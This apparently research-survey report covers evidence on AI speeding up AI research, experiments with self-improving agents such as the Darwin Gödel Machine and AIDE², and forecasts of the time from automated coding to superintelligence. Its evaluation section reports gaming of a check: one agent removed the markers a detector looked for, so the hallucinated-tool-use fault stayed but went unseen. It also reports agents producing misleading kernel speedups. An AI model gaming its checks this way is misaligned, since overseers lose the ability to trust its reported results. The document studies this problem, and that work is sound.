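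In an informal poll in October, staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even an accurate figure would measure researchers' productivity, not the pace of progress. One researcher did say colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas.

The acceleration is better established than its cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

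Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. Training computation is what goes into the models themselves, whereas he is concerned with the computation that researchers use to test ideas. He uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

To double the pace by adding labour alone, a company would need 3.5 times as much labour, from people or AI. If its research computation also doubled, it would need only twice as much labour, and labour would account for just over half of the acceleration. Some of the added labour would come from hiring, so Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50 per cent of the acceleration.

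He argues that AI gives a company a reason to expand its research computation, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. Some of the extra computation would then be an indirect effect of AI, so the 80 per cent could still be roughly right as the share of the acceleration that would not have happened without AI. Tadepalli's lower figure is more relevant for predicting what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

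### Measurements that would reveal a loop

Greenblatt's equation gives a rough way to separate AI's contribution from growth in staff and chips. Suppose a company's rate of progress doubles in a year when its staff grows by half and its research computation doubles. According to the equation, the extra staff and computation would have raised the rate by a factor of 1.5^0.55 × 2^0.45, or about 1.7. That leaves a factor of about 1.2 for AI and everything else. If that factor kept rising each year as the models improved, that would be strong evidence of a loop. The calculation ignores that ideas tend to become harder to find, so AI's true contribution could be larger.

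The company figures published so far say more about the work AI does than about its effect on progress.

| Measurement | What it could reveal | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code from AI | How far AI has taken over writing code | Over 80% at Anthropic |
| Share of research that AI leads | How much work needs only supervision | 26% at Anthropic |
| Agents' running time | How heavily researchers use AI | 3.1 workdays per human workday at OpenAI |
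| Share of decisions made by AI | Whether people still steer the research | Only partial evidence |
| Overall pace of progress | Whether improvement is accelerating | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, from METR |
| Progress per researcher | Whether AI adds more than hiring does | None in either company's September figures |
| Progress per unit of research computation | Whether AI adds more than new chips do | None in either company's September figures |

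OpenAI has a measure close to progress per researcher. Its number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, and more experiments may not produce proportionally more progress. Progress per unit of computation could rise simply because the company hired better people, so someone looking for a self-improvement loop would need both measures.

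The share of decisions made by AI is the closest of these measures to the autonomous sense of recursive self-improvement, but a simple count would be almost meaningless. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, so AI already makes nearly all of them by number. It matters more who makes the few decisions that determine what everyone else works on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The sessions came from Claude Code's users in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI research.

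Outsiders mostly depend on what the companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says these releases are patchy and the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. In October, Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) described one outside report on the companies' attempts to build self-improving AI as a rare look at that work.

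According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Readers can check the public test scores, but they have to take METR's judgement about the causes largely on trust.

Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations a permanent place inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would track measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. They could also publish progress per researcher as an index, with the first year set to 100. This index would reveal much less about Anthropic's methods than the evidence the company redacted.

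## Experiments with systems that improve themselves

At an AI company, it is hard to separate AI's effect on progress from the effect of new staff and chips. Small experiments make this easier because researchers can fix the budget and the underlying model while an AI system rewrites part of itself.

### The cycle and what it can change

Most self-improving systems repeat the same cycle:

1. A model proposes a change, usually by rewriting some code.
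2. The system runs the changed version.
3. A test gives the new version a score.
4. The system keeps the change or discards it, depending on the score.
5. The next round starts from a version that the system has kept.

The easiest part of an AI system to change is the program around the model, often called a harness, which determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and how many attempts it makes. Testing a new harness doesn't require retraining the model. A system can also change the model's training data, weights or training method, but those changes usually take more computation to test.

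Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a simple example of a system that changes a training method. An AI agent edits the script that trains a tiny language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if one measure of quality improves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agent kept about 20 of roughly 700 edits. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11 per cent, and they also worked on a model twice as deep. But the agent is separate from the tiny model, so improving the model did not improve the agent.

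### A test for compounding gains

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement as growth in a system's ability to improve, not just in its performance on tasks. To test for this, researchers can give an improved system and its predecessor the same starting point and resources, then see which makes the better next improvement.

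A rising score alone doesn't show that an agent is getting better at improving itself. Suppose the first version of an agent takes 10 days to find an improvement. The table shows how long each of the first five improvements would take in three cases.

| Improvement | Agents never get better at improving | Each agent needs 20% less time | 20% less time, but each improvement takes 25% more work |
|---|---|---|---|
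| First | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Second | 10 days | 8 days | 10 days |
| Third | 10 days | 6.4 days | 10 days |
| Fourth | 10 days | 5.1 days | 10 days |
| Fifth | 10 days | 4.1 days | 10 days |
| Total | 50 days | 33.6 days | 50 days |

The first and last cases produce identical records, although the agents get better at making improvements only in the last. To tell them apart, researchers would have to have the original agent attempt the fifth improvement too. It would need 10 days in the first case but about 24 in the last (10 × 1.25⁴). An agent can therefore pass the test even when progress is not speeding up.

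### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical "Gödel machine" that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a change is beneficial instead of proving it.

The system starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies a record of one of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent on one test had scored lower than their parents.

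The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which has shorter programming tasks in several languages. The best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original. A leading open-source agent built by people solved 51 per cent. On the full Polyglot test, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure in which the agent makes several attempts and a model picks the best.

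Some of these gains carried over to unseen tasks. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, about twice the original's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only a little above the original's 20. Changing the underlying model also gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent and the original scored 19. But the Polyglot agent, which had evolved with an OpenAI model, beat the original by only about one percentage point when run with two Claude models.

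Zhang and colleagues also came close to running the test for compounding gains. In a second version of the experiment, the original agent wrote every change, so improved agents never helped make later ones.

| | Improved agents write the changes | The original agent writes them all |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench | 50% | 39% |
| Best score on 50 Polyglot tasks | 38% | 28% |
| New SWE-bench agents that could still edit code | 51% | 32.5% |
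| Cost of a SWE-bench run | about $22,000 | about $10,000 |

The improved agents seem to have been better at making improvements. They broke their own code less often, and progress under the original agent soon tapered off. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so its lead there is probably not due to chance. But the full system took two weeks and cost more than twice as much, partly because better agents tended to cost more to run. With another $12,000, the original agent might have closed some of the gap.

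The machine also could not change how it chose parents from the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents let an agent edit the procedure that makes the modifications. Another weakness is that an agent's own score may not predict how good its descendants will be. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by using the performance of whole family lines to guide its search.

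### Eight days of AIDE²

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-day run of AIDE², a system that their company, Weco AI, built to work without human help. In the system's inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model or solving a programming puzzle. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's program. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the research agent's grade on data that the agent never sees. Every version gets the same amount of money per task, so a higher grade means better research.

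The system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. Those seven raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a commercial agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. They came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so successful rewrites did not come faster as the agent improved, and none of the last 14 rewrites was kept. Two other runs kept only two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then compared four agents on tests that had played no part in the selection. Higher scores are better.

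| Unseen test | Original agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Built by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine-learning research (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The weather forecasting gain is the most impressive, because none of the selection tasks resembled forecasting. But almost all the progress on three of the tests came in the first 47 steps. After that, only the programming contest score clearly rose.

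The new program also helped some models more than others. On the programming contests, with $20 to spend per run, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final program, higher than the 1,796 that the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored with the original one. But on the machine-learning contests, the final program made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5's results. Some of what a better program provides may be redundant for a strong model, which would limit how much a loop can improve by changing the program alone.

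The research agent got better over the eight-day run, but Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting. Because the research agent never took over that job, the run could not show compounding gains.

To find out what would happen if it did, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They gave the rewriting job to the evolved agent from step 47 in three runs and to the human-built agent in three others. All six runs started from the same research agent and lasted 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The evolved agent's runs approached their final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, which would be a large gain if more runs confirmed it, but three runs each are too few to tell. The researchers considered the result inconclusive and said a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

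The ignition test is also hard to pass, because it compares the evolved agent with a human-built one that took two years to engineer, rather than with its ancestor at step 0. The evolved agent could have become much better at rewriting programs since then and still only matched the human-built one.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's own AI

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves algorithms for tasks that people choose. A user supplies a starting program and a way to score new versions. Gemini models then suggest edits, guided by a database of earlier attempts and their scores. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The system matched the best known solution on about 75 per cent of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about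 20 per cent.

Some of AlphaEvolve's tasks come from Google's own AI work. One was to speed up a kernel used to train Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that performs a core calculation on a chip. Google Cloud reports that the new kernel is 23 per cent faster and cuts Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it has helped speed up the training of the family of models it depends on. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models.

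But the loop is weak. If training a model takes 100 days, the new kernel saves one day. The two percentages imply that the old kernel took up about 5 per cent of training time, so even an instantaneous replacement would save only about five days. Gains of this kind would compound only if a model that arrived one day sooner found the next saving noticeably faster, and it is hard to see why it would. To strengthen the loop, AlphaEvolve would need to find many such savings, or a change that made the models themselves much more capable.

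AlphaEvolve's other contributions to Google's computing are also useful but gradual. A better way to schedule tasks recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports that engineers now regularly use the system to design AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for cache replacement, which determine what a computer keeps in its fastest memory. Similar work had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

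Other companies have made larger gains with AlphaEvolve. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had probably already found most of the easy improvements to Gemini's training, which leaves fewer for AlphaEvolve to find. A self-improvement loop at a leading AI company would likewise start from code that is already hard to improve.

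### Training data, weights and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms of recursive improvement: better system designs, better data, and a better division of labour among agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² and AlphaEvolve mostly produce better designs.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, presents SEAL, a system that lets a model change its own weights by improving the data it learns from. The model reads a passage and writes study notes, and training on the notes adjusts its weights. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. If its answers improve, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write similar notes.

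The model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training on the passage alone. Adding its own notes to the training data raised this to 39.7 per cent, and notes it wrote after two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0 per cent. Notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

The improved model was therefore better than its predecessor at producing useful changes to its weights, which is one step of the kind that the compounding test requires. But this step doesn't obviously lead to another, since learning facts from a passage doesn't make a model better at writing notes. The model also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones. Testing a single set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, because each test required some training. That is quick for a small model, but a large one would need far more computation.

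Researchers have tested division of labour the least. In one modest example, the Darwin Gödel Machine makes several attempts and lets a model choose between them. A stronger experiment would let a group of agents reorganise itself, then test whether the old or new organisation finds the next improvement sooner on the same chips.

### Levels of self-improvement

Several groups have proposed ways to grade self-improving systems. A paper posted by researchers in China on 10 September 2026 describes five levels and a path to "the last AI built by humans", a system that could create its own successors. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) reports that people lead most of the development at the lower levels, and that AI becomes more capable of directing its own improvement at the higher ones.

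Weco's ignition test sets a single threshold for letting an agent take over the outer loop, which is that it must run the loop better than the agent that produced it. The test measures whether improvements compound, not whether the agent can work autonomously, so AIDE²'s eight days without human help do not count towards passing it.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) arranges existing research into seven milestones according to what improves and who drives the improvement. It distinguishes between a better solution to one task, a lasting improvement to a system, and recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm is a better solution to one task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tools are a lasting improvement because later agents inherit them. They also count as recursive self-improvement to the extent that they help those agents make better changes to their own code.

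The evidence for recursive gains is still limited to a few such cases. Wen and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They find that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement, and they warn that repeated optimisation alone is not evidence of it.

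| System | What it changes | Evidence that the improver got better |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Training method of a tiny model | None, because a separate agent writes the edits |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Program around a fixed model | 50% against 39%, at more than twice the cost |
| AIDE² | Program around a fixed model | Inconclusive, 0.780 against 0.782 |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, including some for training Gemini | A 1% cut in training time, too small to show an effect |
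| SEAL | A model's training data and weights | 47.0% against 39.7%, for writing study notes |

### The evaluation problem

A self-improvement loop can improve a system only as far as its measure of success is accurate. If the measure has a flaw, the loop will tend to select changes that exploit it, because those changes get high scores.

Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes pretended to use a tool and invented the result. Their program detected this by searching the model's text for markers that should appear only when it had really used a tool. One agent reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, which prevented detection but left the fault in place. Such cheating was more common when agents could see the code that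 checked them.

AIDE² had better protection because it graded agents on hidden data. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best version on the visible score, so a system that relied on that score would have accepted them. The agents also became less likely to cheat on an unrelated task. Srikanth and colleagues had them write kernels, then checked whether each kernel's apparent speedup also occurred in real training. The share of misleading results fell from 55 per cent for the original agent to 32 per cent for the final one, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent. Nobody knows which rewrites brought the rate down.

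Even when no agent cheats, a loop can keep a useless rewrite because it scored well by chance. Suppose a system tries 100 useless rewrites, and random variation shifts their scores by a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of them will typically score about 0.025 higher than the original. The seven rewrites that AIDE² kept raised its grade by an average of 0.011 each. Its results on unseen tests show that much of the overall gain was real, but some of the individual rewrites may have been worthless. One of the seven included a new rule for choosing between solutions, but the rule never changed a choice on those tests.

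The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent may also have benefited from luck. It scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that the system used for selection but 30.7 per cent on the full test, while the original agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Larger tests would reduce the role of luck but cost more, and testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks already cost about $350.

Much of AI research also lacks a quick and reliable score. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computation testing one idea, but it can't work on problems that require people to carry out the experiments. An automatic score works well for the speed of a kernel, but less well for a new training method whose benefits appear only in a large model, or for a research direction that may take years to produce results. Der Spiegel (2026) points out that an open-ended loop may stop after its first round if the AI can't tell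 whether what it has made is any good. People can make that judgement, but their reviews then become a bottleneck.

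## Forecasts of the time between the stages

The experiments with self-improving systems lasted days or weeks, too short to show how long a whole AI company would need to get from automated coding to superintelligence. Several forecasters have estimated this time, but they measure it between different milestones, so two forecasters who expect much the same future can give estimates of one year and seven years.

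### Why subtracting dates overstates the gap

Most forecasters publish a date for each milestone, but subtracting one date from another may not give their forecast of the time between them. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave his forecasts in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *50*). His median was about 2032 for the automated coder, which can replace a leading company's coding staff, and about 2035 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Those dates are about three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years.

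The figures differ because either wait could be very long. Suppose the first milestone has a 60 per cent chance of taking 2 years and otherwise takes 10, and the next has a 60 per cent chance of taking 1 more year and otherwise takes 6 more. The median gap is then 1 year. But there is only a 36 per cent chance that both waits are short, so the median for reaching the later milestone is 8 years from now, 6 years after the median for the earlier one.

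Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) show the same effect. His median dates for parity in AI research and for top-expert AI are about 3.5 years apart, but he estimates the gap at about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. He also expects a shorter gap if parity comes early.

### How the AI Futures Project models the gap

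In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then adjusts for how much AI would speed them up. If people would need three years and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes about seven months. The forecast assumes that the company developing the AI gets no new chips. Lifland considers the human-only times the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

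The group replaced this method in December 2025 with a single model of the whole path, which AI Futures divides into three parts.

**Automating coding.** The model first estimates when the automated coder will arrive. It originally did this by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would have. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

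The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. If uplift had been 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the same calculation would give 3.7 years.

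Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The methods are not fully independent, though, because he chose the inputs for each. According to the update, its authors may also have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their views.

**Automating research taste.** Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold, because the company would still have a limited supply of chips and would be no better at choosing experiments. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. In his latest estimate, the best researcher at a company gets about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. The model estimates how quickly AI will go from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's, based on how quickly it has moved through the human range in other fields.

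Once AI has better research taste than any person, each gain in software efficiency improves its taste further, but the next gain takes more research to find. In the model, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises research effort by M orders of magnitude, and the next tenfold gain needs β orders of magnitude more accumulated research. If M is greater than β, better taste alone is enough to accelerate progress.

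The December model was less favourable to an intelligence explosion than AI 2027's. In AI 2027, each doubling of the speed-up in research took about 30 per cent less time than the last. In the December model's median case, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months at AI 2027's rate and six and a half years at the December model's. The full December model is faster because it also includes new chips and better coding. In 38 per cent of its simulations, improvements in taste alone were enough to make each doubling shorter than the last.

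With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26 per cent chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43 per cent chance within three. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI that helps design and manufacture chips. In the AXRP interview he put the median time at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten.

### What changed after AI 2027

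The group has revised its dates and its gaps for different reasons.

| Revision | Dates | Time from automated coding onwards |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later in the model | Longer, though with a 38% chance of being as short as AI 2027's median |
| April 2026 | Automated coder about 1.5 years sooner | Little change between the medians, because top-expert AI also moved about 1.5 years sooner |
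| Summer 2026 | Slightly sooner | Longer in the model, which now allows time to train each new AI |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. Neither development was evidence about what would happen after coding was automated.

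The summer revision did concern the time between the stages. It added the time it takes to train a model with each new method, which earlier versions of the forecast had ignored, and this made very fast progress less likely. Training time had made little difference in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which let developers keep shortening their training runs.

Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, caps the model's time from the automated coder to top-expert AI at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability, to allow for AI that speeds up chip production. He also sets a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of the simulations to allow for unforeseen delays.

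These forecasts now assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible. Governments could make the gap much longer. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence by a decade; it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The two countries pause development at top-expert AI in the mid-2030s (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), so the gap would depend mainly on a treaty.

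### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. Changing the one that sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, uses eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. Kwa assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in AI research in January 2026. The median simulation reaches 99 per cent in the second half of 2032, about six and a half years later.

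The model's main equation is

research output ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of tasks that AI has automated, C is computing power, and α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power add. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. At 99 per cent automation, they can concentrate on the last hundredth of the work, which has the same effect as having a hundred times as many researchers.

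A hundredfold increase in labour raises research output by a factor of only 1.6 to 5, because Kwa's range for α is about 0.1 to 0.35. In most simulations, output still grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. More of that growth comes from computing power than from labour.

The most important uncertainties are the speed of automation and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Kwa assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise the automated share from 50 to 73 per cent. By the same formula, raising it from 50 to 99 per cent requires a factor of between about 1,000 and 240 million. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year at the start of the simulation, and at that rate the rise to 99 per cent would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

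Kwa does not use the model to forecast what happens after AI has automated research. The model treats choosing experiments and writing code as one kind of work, and in it, AI never becomes much better than people at choosing experiments. It also assumes that AI never automates all of the work. The model therefore leaves out the mechanism that produces the shortest gaps between stages in the AI Futures Project's simulations. If superhuman skill at choosing experiments makes research far more efficient, progress after 2032 could be much faster than the model predicts.

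### Estimates from judgement

Cotra gave rougher estimates, without a model, in Planned Obsolescence in April 2026. She expected AI research to reach adequacy, the point at which AIs could make some progress alone, within a couple of years. She thought parity, when losing the AIs would hurt research more than losing the people, could follow a couple of years later. She expected supremacy, when people would only slow AI research down, within a year after parity.

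Redwood Research gives Greenblatt's median forecast for parity in AI research as early 2031 and Cotra's as early 2030. One of Greenblatt's reasons for caution is that AI's judgement seems to improve more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. When he tested AI on two very large software projects, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research problem that people had already worked on heavily, it made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. It was bad at finding ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

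None of these forecasters estimates the time until AI exceeds all human research. Greenblatt comes closest by forecasting a broader parity, which covers research in energy, materials, biotechnology and other fields, as well as manufacturing and everything else that AI production and war require. His median for this is late 2034, more than three and a half years after his median for parity in AI research. As with his other dates, the difference between the medians probably overstates the gap he expects. The gap also includes the time AI needs to master physical work, which might not be necessary to exceed human research in mathematics or computing.

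Forecasts differ most on physical work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who debates her, thinks this may never happen.

### Surveys and a workshop

The research group AI Impacts surveyed a large number of AI researchers in 2023. Their median forecast was 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task, and 2116 for when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The 69 years between these answers can't be a forecast of a gap, because a machine that outperforms people at every task could also do every job. AI Futures notes that the answers also changed a lot depending on whether AI Impacts asked for a probability by a given year or a year for a given probability.

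Respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A majority gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly right. Many of them probably had no single picture of the future that fitted all their answers.

Respondents to the 2022 version estimated the gap directly. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. That is much slower than Lifland's forecast, although he measures from automated coding, an easier milestone. These researchers answered before AI could do long software tasks or prove famous theorems, so their views may have changed.

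A smaller group of experts met in July 2025 at a workshop on automated AI research. In its January 2026 report, CSET concludes that very high levels of automation are possible and could be a major strategic surprise, but that experts disagree about how likely they are. Some observers take companies' growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming. Others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already use. Further evidence of this use, such as the share of code that AI writes, fits both views.

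### Forecasters who expect no sharp stages

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will pass through a few decisive thresholds. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their view, no single capability determines when this happens, because a new method still has to become a useful product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work.

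Their disagreement with Lifland is partly about which event marks the end of the interval. A company could have a superintelligent AI researcher in its data centre while most hospitals and factories still worked much as before, and both forecasts could then be right. But they also disagree with him about how quickly AI itself could advance. Narayanan's argument that AI has to learn many skills inside real organisations implies that even a very good AI researcher could not quickly produce an AI that matched top experts in every field. AI research can produce better ways of learning from data, but these would not replace years of experience in a hospital.

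### Definitions and bottlenecks

The table lists the main forecasts of gaps. Dates in the first column are for the forecast, not the milestone.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time between | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Automated coding | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Scenario, with human-only time adjusted for AI's speed-up |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | Top-expert AI | Median 1.25 years | Simulation and judgement |
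| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median 2 years, 80th percentile about 10 | Simulation and judgement |
| METR, February 2026 | A quarter to a half of AI research tasks automated | 99% automated | Median about 6.5 years | Simulation with eight parameters |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Parity in AI research | Top-expert AI | Median about 1.75 years, if parity comes before 2035 | Judgement |
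| Cotra, April 2026 | Adequacy in AI research | Parity in AI research | A couple of years | Judgement |
| Cotra, April 2026 | Parity in AI research | Supremacy in AI research | Within 1 year | Judgement |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Human-level machines | Machines vastly better at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 | Survey |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | No single threshold | Transformed economy | Decades | Historical comparison |

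METR's figure of six and a half years looks like an outlier mainly because it counts from a much earlier starting point. It includes most of the time needed to reach the automated coder in Lifland's model, which he leaves out of his interval. The end point also affects the length. Lifland's median rises from 1.25 to 2 years when he extends the same forecast from top-expert AI to superintelligence.

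Greenblatt's gap is half a year longer than Lifland's, even though his definitions should make it shorter. He starts at a later milestone, since parity in AI research requires more than automated coding, and stops at nearly the same one. The difference is small compared with either man's uncertainty, but it suggests that Greenblatt expects slower progress between the same levels of ability.

Among forecasters who focus on AI research, changing the milestones typically changes the gap between them by a factor of two to five, while uncertainty about bottlenecks can change it by a factor of more than ten. Using the same two definitions throughout, Lifland gives a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 20 per cent chance that it takes ten years or more. The length of the gap depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas become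 harder to find, and on how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows progress.

### How well past forecasts have done

Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly accurate, though some were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in a survey with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7. For a test of computer use, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. For a test of hacking, the forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82.

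AI 2027, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project's summer update estimates that progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This is a good record for a scenario that many readers found extreme, though the group was assessing its own work. Some of its other forecasts are hard to prove wrong because their ranges are wide. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one of the adjusted forecasts for a superhuman coder was 2030, with a range from 2026 to after 2050.

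Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance at about 6 per cent, using his own more precise definition. A forecast can look wrong long before its date and still turn out to be close. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons, already above what the long-run trend implied, seemed much too low by March but was close to METR's figure in November. Other predictions are hard to score. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that this seemed clearly wrong after AI proved dozens of theorems, but that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

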